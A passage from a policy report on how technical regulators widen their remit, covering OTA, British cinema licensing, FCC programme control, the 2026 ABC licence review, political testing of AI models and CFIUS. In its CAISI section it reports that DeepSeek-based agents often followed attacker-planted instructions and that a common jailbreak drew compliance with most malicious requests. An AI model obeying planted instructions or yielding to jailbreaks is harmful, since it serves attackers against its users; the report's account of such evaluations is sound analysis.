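If the agency enforces at 6 and its funding is about to run out, the House can refuse to renew the funding. The threat is credible because the House would rather have enforcement at 0 than at 6. The agency has to come down to 4 to get its money, even if the president would prefer 8. In practice, Congress funds agencies in large bills, so the House would have to hold up much other funding as well. An appropriations rider is easier to use because it blocks only the activity the House dislikes.

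The model also assumes that the agency and the politicians deal with each other only once, but officials who exploit a disagreement this year may be punished in the next budget. Presidents can also fire agency heads or issue orders without the approval of either chamber. An American agency's ideal policy is therefore likely to be close to the president's, and drift often means movement towards what the president wants.

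Countries also differ in how easily they can correct an agency. McNollgast places the United States, where a bill can be blocked at many points, near one extreme and the United Kingdom near the other. British ministers with a majority can correct an agency fairly easily, so it is unlikely to drift far for long unless they are content to let it.

The model describes how far agencies can drift from the original bargain, but not how often they want to. If agencies with room to drift usually kept to the bargain, the model would be wrong, or at least unimportant.

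### Agencies that refuse work

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) gives the main argument that agencies often do not widen their remit. The policy consultant davekasten lists several of its cases in a review. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could not solve drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less oversight from the Pentagon.

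Wilson's explanation is that agencies develop a culture around the work they already do. Staff of the Social Security Administration were proud of getting pension cheques out on time and cheered when their offices opened at night and on weekends. Then Congress put the agency in charge of disability benefits, and staff had to decide which applicants were really disabled. Morale collapsed, and the agency missed its deadlines.

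These cases are a serious problem for Niskanen's theory, although Ting doubts some of Wilson's reasoning. Extra cost, for example, should not bother an agency if the legislature pays for the new task. Ting suspects that officials may instead fear losing slack, the spare money and time they can use as they like. It is also hard to predict which tasks an agency will see as conflicting with its mission.

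Officials sometimes ask to give up a task they already have. In 1920 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, to draw up a national plan for railway mergers. Carpenter recounts that the commission asked Congress every year from 1926 to 1928 to take the job back.

Wilson and Carpenter can be reconciled, because an agency may resist unfamiliar work that others push on it and still expand into work that its staff believe in. Pinchot wanted the forests because foresters thought they could manage them better. A technical review body is therefore most likely to expand on its own initiative into tasks that resemble its present ones, while legislators or presidents will more often have to impose unfamiliar ones.

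### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a broad subject and little power, and neither changed in over two decades. Congress created it in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the founding act required it to supply unbiased information on the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology, a description that excludes very little.

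Other parts of the charter were tight. OTA could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair or its congressional board, or if its director decided to after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The act barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, and Congress capped its staff for most of its life. Its budget still rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. It produced about 750 studies and other papers but never gained decision-making power.

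Leaders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also chose to be cautious. After Congress clashed with a director who left within a year, his successor, Jack Gibbons, kept the office out of controversy, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). OTA set out policy options and avoided taking firm positions. By 1991, a joint study by a conservative and a centrist think tank found that members of both parties considered it highly credible.

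In 1995 a new Republican majority removed OTA's funding anyway. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, praised OTA's work but said that other agencies could do it. He also accused it of having "increased its mission to other areas beyond science". That charge is weak, since the 1972 act expressly covered social and political effects. Other critics complained that reports could take 18 months or more, or that they favoured Democrats. Complaints of bias were loudest over a study that doubted President Reagan's missile defence plan.

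Cato Unbound connects OTA's end to its caution. It quotes the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote a history of the office, as saying that OTA's role in policymaking was less formal than that of its sister agencies. No permit or budget had to wait for an OTA report, so Congress could close the office without disrupting anything. Carpenter's theory also fits, because many members of Congress did not believe OTA offered anything unique.

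A body does not necessarily have to expand to survive. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, has remained advisory, as OTA did, and is still open. OTA's history shows that a modest remit does not protect a body from cuts, and that a broad subject may not bring power over decisions. CAISI is similarly exposed to cuts because it also advises and depends on yearly funding.

The need for the work remained. In 2001 Congress told its audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try a technology assessment, and GAO had produced 16 by the end of 2019. But the instructions came in reports accompanying spending bills, and as of 2020 no statute gave GAO the task. This is a borderline case under this report's definition of scope creep, because Congress put its wishes in writing without changing GAO's charter. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES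 Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would write GAO's technology office into law. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million to revive OTA itself (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

### The selection problem

People remember agencies that expanded far beyond their remit. An office that inspected the same kind of boiler for sixty years attracts no criticism, and probably nobody has written its history. Anyone who judges by well-known cases will therefore overestimate how common scope creep is.

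Imagine 200 technical bodies, 10 of which expand beyond their charters. Eight of those 10 become famous, along with 2 of the 190 that stay within their charters. Someone who studies only the famous bodies will find that 80 percent of them expanded, compared with 5 percent of all 200.

Studying only the bodies that widened their remit also distorts conclusions about causes. Suppose that, of 200 bodies, all 10 that widened their remit had vague charters, but so did 100 of the other 190. A study of those 10 would find a vague charter every time, although 100 of the 110 bodies with vague charters kept to their remit. Vagueness would still be a risk factor, but a much weaker one than the 10 cases suggest.

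The cases in this report have the same bias. The FDA, the Atomic Energy Commission and CISA are useful because their remits changed. Wilson's examples of refusal may be biased in a similar way, since a department that tries to give away most of its budget is more memorable than one that quietly accepts another programme.

The studies cited here do not establish what share of technical bodies widen their remit over a given period. Ting cites a figure of 246 new agencies from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 work, but it does not measure how often existing agencies took on tasks beyond their charters. Carpenter draws on more than 50,000 pages of original documents and data on over 7,000 civil servants, but this evidence comes mainly from three departments.

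A study that could settle why some agencies widen their remit and others do not would draw technical bodies at random from a complete list, including those that no longer exist. Researchers would compare each body's charter with its actual work at intervals of a few years, checking what it reviews, which harms it considers, what powers it uses and what standard it applies in its decisions. They would also have to record who made each change, to avoid counting expansion by legislation as creep. Sunset reviews partly avoid the bias toward notorious agencies, because legislatures examine agencies on a fixed timetable.

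## From technical licensing to control of content

Cinema licences in Britain began as a fire precaution, and within a few years they had become the basis of film censorship. In the United States, Congress introduced radio licences to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals, but the licences eventually gave federal officials a say over programmes. In both cases nobody could operate without a licence, and the law let officials consider more than the original technical problem when they granted one.

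### Cinema licences in Britain

Early film stock was made of cellulose nitrate, which catches fire easily and keeps burning even under water. In 1909 Parliament passed the Cinematograph Act to make film shows safer. Anyone showing inflammable film to the public now needed a licence from the local council, and the Home Secretary wrote safety regulations on matters such as fire-resistant enclosures for projectors.

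The act also let councils grant licences on whatever "terms and conditions" they chose, within those regulations. The London County Council used this power to make cinemas close on Sundays. The Bermondsey Bioscope Company opened on a Sunday anyway and argued that Parliament had given councils power only over safety. In *London County Council v Bermondsey Bioscope* (1911), the High Court sided with the council, reading the act as giving councils a general discretion to set conditions that were not unreasonable.

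The Sunday rule was scope creep, even though a court found it lawful. The risk of fire in a cinema is no higher on a Sunday than on a Saturday. The council was using the same licensing power to guard against a new harm, offence to people who kept Sunday as a day of rest. The act's stated purpose was safety. Defenders of the ruling can reply that Parliament chose the loose wording, but councils could have used it for conditions on exits, seating and staff.

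The next step was to judge the films themselves. Film companies faced hundreds of councils with different ideas of decency, so in 1912 they set up the British Board of Film Censors, a private body that would view every film once for the whole country. The board had no legal power, but its verdicts mattered because councils licensed cinemas on the condition that they show only films the board had passed.

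The courts accepted this arrangement as long as councils could overrule the board. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the High Court struck down such a condition because the council had handed its discretion to a private body. Councils then reworded the condition to keep the power to overrule, and in *Mills v London County Council* (1925) the court accepted the new version. Judges sometimes required a condition to relate to the use of the cinema itself, but this requirement did not stop councils from judging films. In 1915, for example, judges rejected a Halifax rule that kept unaccompanied children out after nine in the evening, because it concerned children's welfare in general.

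The board's concerns went well beyond indecency. During the First World War, its president, T. P. O'Connor, listed 43 grounds for cutting films, including the relations of capital and labour and scenes that showed British officers in India in an odious light. In 1926 the board refused a certificate to *Battleship Potemkin*, Sergei Eisenstein's revolutionary film about a mutiny in the Russian navy, and a law about fire helped keep it out of British cinemas.

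Parliament eventually addressed content openly in the Cinematograph Act 1952, which extended licensing to non-flammable film and required councils to keep children out of unsuitable films. Manufacturers were giving up nitrate stock at about the same time, so licensing continued after the fire danger that originally justified it had passed. English councils still have the final say over which films a local cinema may show.

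Britain might have had film censorship even without the 1909 act. Pennsylvania and Ohio passed laws specifically to create film censorship boards in 1911 and 1913, so demand for censorship was strong at the time. The act's loose licensing power mainly affected how censorship came about in Britain, which got a national system without Parliament voting for one, so opponents had no bill to oppose.

### Radio licences in the United States

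Two radio stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the commerce secretary, who issued radio licences, could not hold stations to particular frequencies, and many stations began to change frequency and power as they liked. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

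Engineers can work out how many stations fit on the dial, but not who should get a frequency when applicants outnumber frequencies. Congress told the commission to choose according to the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Officials therefore had to compare stations, and the most obvious difference between two stations is what they broadcast. Congress could have used a lottery or an auction instead of this standard. The economist Ronald Coase proposed selling frequencies in 1959, and Congress authorised auctions for some licences in 1993.

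John Brinkley, who ran the station KFKB in Kansas, was an early target. He was famous for implanting goat glands in men who wanted their virility back. On air, he read letters from sick listeners and prescribed numbered medicines, which pharmacists sold under an arrangement that paid him a share. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal the next year. The court reasoned that this was not censorship, because the commission had not inspected any broadcast in advance and had only considered the station's past conduct to judge whether a renewal would serve the public.

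Brinkley was a danger to his listeners' health, but the next major case concerned opinions. Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher in Los Angeles, used his church's station to attack Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials. In 1931, four years after Congress had passed a law to clear up interference, the commission took the station off the air because of his sermons. The same court upheld the decision in 1932 on similar grounds.

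#### NBC and the scarcity argument

In the early 1940s the FCC wrote rules that limited how tightly the national networks could bind local stations by contract. NBC sued, arguing that Congress had meant the commission to deal only with technical and engineering matters. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Communications Act did not limit the commission to supervising radio traffic but also gave it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". One of the rules led NBC to sell its second network, which became ABC.

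According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission’s (FCC’s) Authority Over Broadcasters’ Programming* (2025), the Court reasoned that because there are not enough frequencies for everyone who wants to broadcast, the government may license radio in a way it could not license newspapers. The technical fact that had justified licensing now also justified weaker free speech rights for licence holders.

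#### The fairness doctrine

From 1949 the FCC required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable hearing, a policy known as the fairness doctrine. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticizing the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to comply. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the doctrine.

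The Fairness Doctrine changed three of the four parts of the charter. The object had expanded from signals to programmes, and the harm from interference to one-sided debate. To settle a case, the commission now had to decide whether a station had been fair. The fourth part, the formal power to refuse to renew a licence, was the same as in 1927.

It is less clear whether Congress or the FCC had made the decision. Congress had chosen the broad standard, and in 1959 it amended the Communications Act with wording that seemed to endorse the fairness doctrine. The Supreme Court relied on that wording in *Red Lion*. But in 1986 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never made the doctrine a legal requirement. Under that ruling, the FCC had created the doctrine itself and could drop it without Congress.

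In 1985, under its chairman Mark Fowler, the Federal Communications Commission concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, because any such programme could bring demands for free airtime. Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. The commission then abolished the doctrine in 1987, in a case about advertisements that a Syracuse television station had aired for a nuclear power plant. Regulators rarely give up a power over speech that most members of Congress want them to keep, and theories that expect agencies to hoard power do not explain this decision well.

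Much of the FCC's authority over programmes survived. Congress legislated some of this expansion, such as the ban on indecent language and the rule that stations must offer rival candidates equal opportunities. The commission itself made the policy against "news distortion", which dates from 1969 and forbids deliberately falsifying news about a significant event. The Congressional Research Service explains that a complaint needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as instructions from managers or proof of bribery, and that showing a report was false is not enough.

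That is a demanding test, but officials decide when to apply it. In October 2024 a conservative law firm complained about how CBS had edited an interview with Vice President Kamala Harris. The FCC's enforcement staff dismissed the complaint on January 16, 2025, days before President Trump took office. By February 5, under new leadership, the commission had obtained the full transcript and video from CBS and was inviting public comment on them, though neither the interview nor the policy had changed. In November 2025 seven former FCC chairs and commissioners asked the agency to repeal the policy.

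### Why the ban on censorship did not stop this

Under section 326 of the Communications Act, nothing in the act "shall be understood or construed to give the Commission the power of censorship", and the commission may not make rules that interfere with free speech by radio. The Radio Act of 1927 had a similar section, so a ban on censorship was already in force when Brinkley and Shuler lost their licences.

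Section 326's ban on censorship failed to protect stations, mainly because courts gave "censorship" a narrow meaning. The Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) that the section stops the commission from checking material before broadcast, but allows it to consider past programmes when deciding whether a station serves the public interest. This later review can harm a station more than a censor's cut to a script would, because a station refused renewal over one programme loses its whole business.

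Another weakness was that, in the original act, the section also forbade obscene, indecent or profane language on the air. Congress moved that ban to the criminal code only in 1948. Officials who enforced it had to judge what stations broadcast, so Congress had never taken content out of their remit.

A rule of construction also has no effect until a broadcaster brings a case, and broadcasters have good reasons not to. A network may need the same commission's approval for a merger or licence transfer next year. It can avoid a fight by dropping a presenter, and then no court reviews the pressure.

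Section 326 has had some effect. The FCC does not read scripts in advance, and opponents of its decisions can cite a statute as well as the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could amend the section to bar the FCC from considering past programmes, or political commentary in particular, when it renews, revokes or transfers a licence, which would cover the decision that stations fear most.

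### The early review of ABC's licences

On April 28, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau ordered eight television stations owned by ABC, part of the Walt Disney Company, to apply for licence renewal by May 28. The day before, President Trump had told the network to fire its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about the president and first lady, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The licences, for stations in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and five other markets, had been due for renewal between 2028 and 2031 (Fortune, 2026). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the FCC that the agency had not ordered an early renewal in more than 50 years, and had never ordered one for all the stations a national network owned.

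NTD's *FCC Orders Early Review of Disney's ABC Station Licenses* (2026) quotes the order, which called early renewal "essential" under the public interest standard. The bureau tied early renewal to an existing investigation into whether Disney's diversity policies amounted to unlawful discrimination. The FCC did not mention Kimmel as a reason. Its regulations allow it to call in a renewal early when an investigation requires it.

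The FCC was still far from taking away a licence. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner who opposed the order, described the procedure in *FCC's Egregious Assault on the First Amendment Will Fail* (2026). Each station has its own licence and would get its own review. To refuse a renewal, the commission has to take public comments and hold a hearing before an administrative law judge, whose decision the station can appeal to the full commission and then to the courts. The FCC has the burden of proof throughout, and the process could take years.

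A review can do damage even if the licence is never in real danger. The station has to pay lawyers and produce documents, and its owner has to plan for the possibility of losing the licence. The review also gives the network's critics somewhere to take their complaints. The order concerned hiring, but within weeks, according to the Reporters Committee, a coalition of conservative groups asked the FCC to reject the renewals, arguing that the network's news was biased.

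#### The lawsuit

ABC filed the applications on time under protest, calling the order "unlawful, arbitrary, and unconstitutional", according to the Washington Examiner's *ABC objects to ‘unlawful’ early license renewal for television stations* (2026). On August 18, ABC, Disney and the stations sued in the federal district court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) shows that they filed a declaration from Mark Fowler, who led the FCC when it turned against the fairness doctrine in the 1980s. Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the FCC to tell the court if it sent any of the licences to a hearing, and to appear the next business day if it did.

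In its defence, the commission argued that ABC was in the wrong court because only federal appeals courts may review FCC orders. Its lawyers called the suit premature because the agency had not decided whether to act against Disney, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC asks judge to reject Disney lawsuit over ABC’s licensing*. They also argued that an injunction "would only hobble" the inquiry into discrimination, as MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal* reported. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has defended his actions against ABC more broadly by pointing out that broadcasters must operate in the public interest.

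On November 25, Judge AliKhan blocked the early review. The judge found that ABC was likely to succeed in showing retaliation for protected speech and wrote, "This is not a close case," according to the Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses for now* (2026). *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that the judge also refused to dismiss the suit. In the ruling, AliKhan wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders", according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026). The FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law, and Carr announced an appeal.

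This is a preliminary ruling by one judge, and the appeals court may accept the argument that ABC sued in the wrong place. The argument about discrimination also has some substance, because a broadcaster must obey the FCC's employment rules even if the president dislikes its programming. But the commission was already investigating Disney's hiring and had not needed an early renewal to investigate any other company in five decades. Those facts and the timing make the official reason hard to believe.

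The FCC did all of this under a standard from 1927 and an existing regulation, without having to widen its remit, so the case is better described as politicisation than as scope creep. The scope creep had happened decades earlier, when the commission and the courts settled that licence renewal could depend on a station's programmes.

In the same ruling, Judge AliKhan refused ABC's request to forbid any formal or informal action to coerce the network over its programmes, because ABC had not specified what the future threats might be. The First Amendment already forbids officials to coerce private parties into suppressing speech, as the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), but a network that receives a threatening phone call would have to go back to court to prove the coercion.

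### Political content in AI testing

A fire inspector can check a projector without watching the film, and an engineer can measure a radio signal without listening to the programme. Chatbot testers have to read the content, because most of what a model produces is text. The transcripts that show whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent could just as easily show how it describes the president, so it would take little for testers to go from checking for danger to checking the model's opinions.

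Governments have dealt with this in different ways since 2023. The table compares their approaches on the parts of a charter that matter most here. All of them concern AI models.

| Case | Harm | Power | Standard of decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Includes political dissent | Can keep a service from the public | Does the answer respect "core socialist values"? | The regulators who wrote the rules |
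| CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation | Chinese government narratives, as well as security flaws | Publishes results | Does the answer repeat a misleading narrative? | The president and commerce secretary |
| Executive Order 14319 | Ideological slant | Federal purchasing | Is the model truthful and neutral? | The president |
| FTC proposal | Undisclosed ideological steering | Enforcement against companies | Would a reasonable consumer have expected something else? | The president and the FTC, without a vote in Congress |
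| UK AISI since 2025 | Leaves out bias and free speech | Publishes and advises | How dangerous is the model? | A minister |

#### China's content tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

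A 2024 technical standard set tests for these duties. It lists 31 risks, eight of them related to core socialist values. The others include discrimination, infringement of privacy and theft of trade secrets. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. Two more sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent in the other, which includes questions on China's political system, history and culture. Developers therefore cannot pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether, because it must answer some political questions acceptably.

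None of this is scope creep, because political content was in the charter from the start. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models answer questions on Taiwan's sovereignty, traces Chinese model censorship to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and to 2020 rules on online content, both of which require filtering. The authorities applied an existing system of censorship to a new product. A restraint on scope creep would have made no difference, because the people who set the limits wanted control over content.

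Independent tests suggest that the rules affect what models produce. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on propaganda, included 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government, such as the claim that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with 96 percent of requests on harmless claims but only 18 percent on the critical ones. For the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate fell by 55 percentage points. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied slightly more often on the critical claims than on the harmless ones. Some of the DeepSeek models' gap may come from filters in DeepSeek's service rather than from the models themselves.

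#### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how staff tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

Most of the work was ordinary technical testing. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly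 malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

The evaluation also included a political test. Staff asked each model what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls "politically sensitive questions" and counted the answers that echoed inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many as the American ones. The rates were low, however. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for American models, so the difference in English was roughly twofold.

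CAISI repeated the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in December 2025. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model goes along with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's because staff had added questions since that report. The DeepSeek summary also described the measure in terms of inaccurate and misleading narratives, whereas the new score covers talking points, which can be true.

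In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, including their alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points. He and the commerce secretary control CAISI's charter, so they had the authority to add this work. The decision still widened the harms CAISI tests for, from attacks and weapons to false beliefs, and the skills its testers need. Testers can observe whether an attack on a computer network succeeds, but they have to decide which accounts of Taiwan are misleading before they can count them.

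There is a good case for the test, because a company that builds a news service on a foreign model would want to know that the model distorts history. The results of *InfoOps Bench* also point in the same direction as CAISI's. The test's weakness is that it covers only one government's narratives. A neutral version would include false claims promoted by Washington, Moscow and other governments, and would put the same questions to every model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This sales argument makes the technical results presented with it easier to dismiss.

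CAISI seems to have moved away from political testing since then. In the spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics, and reported no political test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers capabilities, security and safeguards. CAISI did not explain the change in either report, so the test may return.

#### Executive Order 14319

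President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truthfulness (which includes acknowledging uncertainty) and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts models. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts.

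The order applies only to what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. This limit is real, because a company that loses a contract can still sell the same model to everyone else. Any buyer may choose a product that suits its needs, and a tax office has good reason to want a chatbot that does not lecture people.

The limit may hold less well in practice. Training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts might change the model that everybody uses. The standard is also hard to apply evenly. An official can check whether a model gets the date of a battle right, but whether it is neutral on affirmative action depends on what the official considers neutral. The order also names one side's ideology as the problem. A technical office asked to test for compliance would have to adopt the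 White House's definition of neutrality.

#### The FTC's inquiry into ideological bias

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reaches much further because it polices companies' dealings with consumers throughout the economy. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, Trump directed the commission in Executive Order 14365 to explain how this prohibition applies to AI models, and especially to state laws that require changes to accurate outputs (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement under which a company that steers its model towards undisclosed ideological goals could be deceiving its customers. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws and gives Colorado's AI act as an example.

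Part of this fits the old purpose. If a company advertised its chatbot as impartial while secretly training it to favour one party, consumers would not be getting what they paid for, and the FTC could pursue the company as it would the seller of a fake remedy. The America First Legal Foundation, which supports the proposal, made this argument to the commission, saying that a reasonable consumer would not expect a model sold as useful and reliable to favour liberal positions, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*.

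The difficulty for the FTC is deciding whether an answer is distorted. Three scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute objected that the commission would be judging accuracy, which is largely subjective in this field, as if it were judging the health claims of a dietary supplement. The proposal does not fully explain how the commission would recognise ideological bias. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would become an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate" and that the proposal's vagueness would make it easier for officials to pressure developers informally.

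Companies could apparently avoid liability with a prominent disclaimer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative group that wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, points out that the disclaimer would have to tell users that the product has a hidden agenda. A company that believes its model is accurate would have to choose between making a damaging admission and risking a lawsuit. The think tank R Street doubts that the FTC could prove deception when most chatbots already carry warnings about their answers.

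The FTC's choice of examples adds to the suspicion. CyberScoop found that Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration over military uses of its models, appears more than half a dozen times in the proposal's footnotes, often as an example of bias. The proposal does not discuss Elon Musk's public admission that he intervened when answers from his company's Grok model upset him. Its only mention of Grok is in a footnote citing an advertisement for it as a "truth-seeking" companion.

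The FTC proposal is the clearest example of potential scope creep among the cases here. Congress wrote the FTC's charter and has not voted to let it judge a chatbot's politics, and an executive order cannot replace that vote. Policing advertisements for AI would apply an old purpose to a new product, but deciding which answers are ideologically distorted would give the agency a new kind of harm to police and a new standard to apply. The proposal drew more than 300 comments, most critical, and many critics feared that future administrations would use the same power to promote their own views. The commission does not appear to have published a final version since comments closed on July 31.

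#### The British exclusion

Britain took the opposite approach in 2025, when it moved AISI's focus away from bias and free speech and onto serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This narrowed the range of harms and made the standard more technical, since testers no longer had to decide whether a model was fair to different groups.

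The exclusion covers some harms that the institute's testers are well placed to detect. A model that treats job applicants differently by race, for example, can do serious damage even if it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The government left such problems to other regulators, which generally have less access to unreleased models.

The line between technical testing and judging content is also harder to keep than it looks. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and measured how far people's opinions moved. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Persuasion is a capability that a hostile government could exploit, so the study belongs in a security institute's work. The researchers stayed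 clear of most political disputes because they did not judge which opinions were right, but they still had to judge whether thousands of the models' claims were true.

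## From security screening to industrial policy

Screening foreign takeovers for security risks can expand into steering industry. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) began in 1975 by monitoring foreign investment and had no power to block it. Fifty years later, one of its reviews ended with the federal government holding a veto over the closure of American steel plants.

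### What Congress enlarged openly

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order while oil-exporting countries were buying American shares and bonds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2016) cites a Treasury memorandum according to which the order was meant to placate Congress. The National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975) directed the committee to monitor foreign investment and to review cases that might have "major implications for United States national interests". This mandate was very broad, but the committee met only ten times in its first five years.

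In the 1980s the committee investigated deals mostly at the request of the Defense Department. It still had no power to block a purchase in 1985, when a Japanese company wanted to buy an American maker of specialised ball bearings for the military. Even so, the buyer agreed to keep production in the United States, and the purchase went through.

In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, and Pentagon officials feared that Japan would control a major supplier of military chips. Congress responded in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment, which gave the president the power to block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. To use this power, the president needs credible evidence of the threat and must conclude that no other law deals with it adequately. President Reagan assigned the reviews to CFIUS.

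Congress did not define "national security". Treasury officials say each agency on the committee interprets the term to fit its own legislative mandate. But the legislators of 1988 wanted to keep political considerations out of commercial deals, and they specifically rejected the wider economic concerns that a later Congress allowed.

In 2007, after an uproar over a Dubai company's purchase of operations at six American ports, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act gave CFIUS a basis in statute and lengthened the list of factors that reviewers consider. The additions include critical infrastructure, long-term energy needs and, last on the list, any other factor the president or the committee finds appropriate. In 2018 another act extended reviews to some minority investments in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to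 some purchases of land near military bases and ports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) explains.

Congress legislated all of this expansion. The 1988 act widened the committee's power, the 2007 act expanded the harms it considers, and the 2018 act expanded the deals it examines. Opponents could vote against each of them. The open-ended last factor is a harder case, because Congress openly voted to let the executive branch decide what else matters. In 2022 President Biden issued an order that elaborated on the factors and gave more attention to supply chains, technological leadership and investment trends across whole industries. These can affect security, but they are also typical concerns of an industry ministry.

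Officials do not always use the discretion they have. In 2022 the Treasury concluded that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota, although the purchase had alarmed members of Congress. The department later added more bases to the list of those near which a land purchase triggers a review.

### How delay becomes a bargain

Presidents rarely block a deal. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 2,263 full notices of transactions and nine presidential decisions over ten years. The table gives figures for selected years. Declarations, which the committee has accepted since 2018, are a shorter form of filing.

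| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | – | 79 | 27 | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 158 | 66 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 88 | 29 | 1 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 | 61 | 2 |

These are counts of filings, so a company that withdraws a notice and refiles appears twice. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because CFIUS saw no way to remove the risk or because the companies would not accept its terms. The committee attached conditions to 25 notices, about 12 percent. By the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

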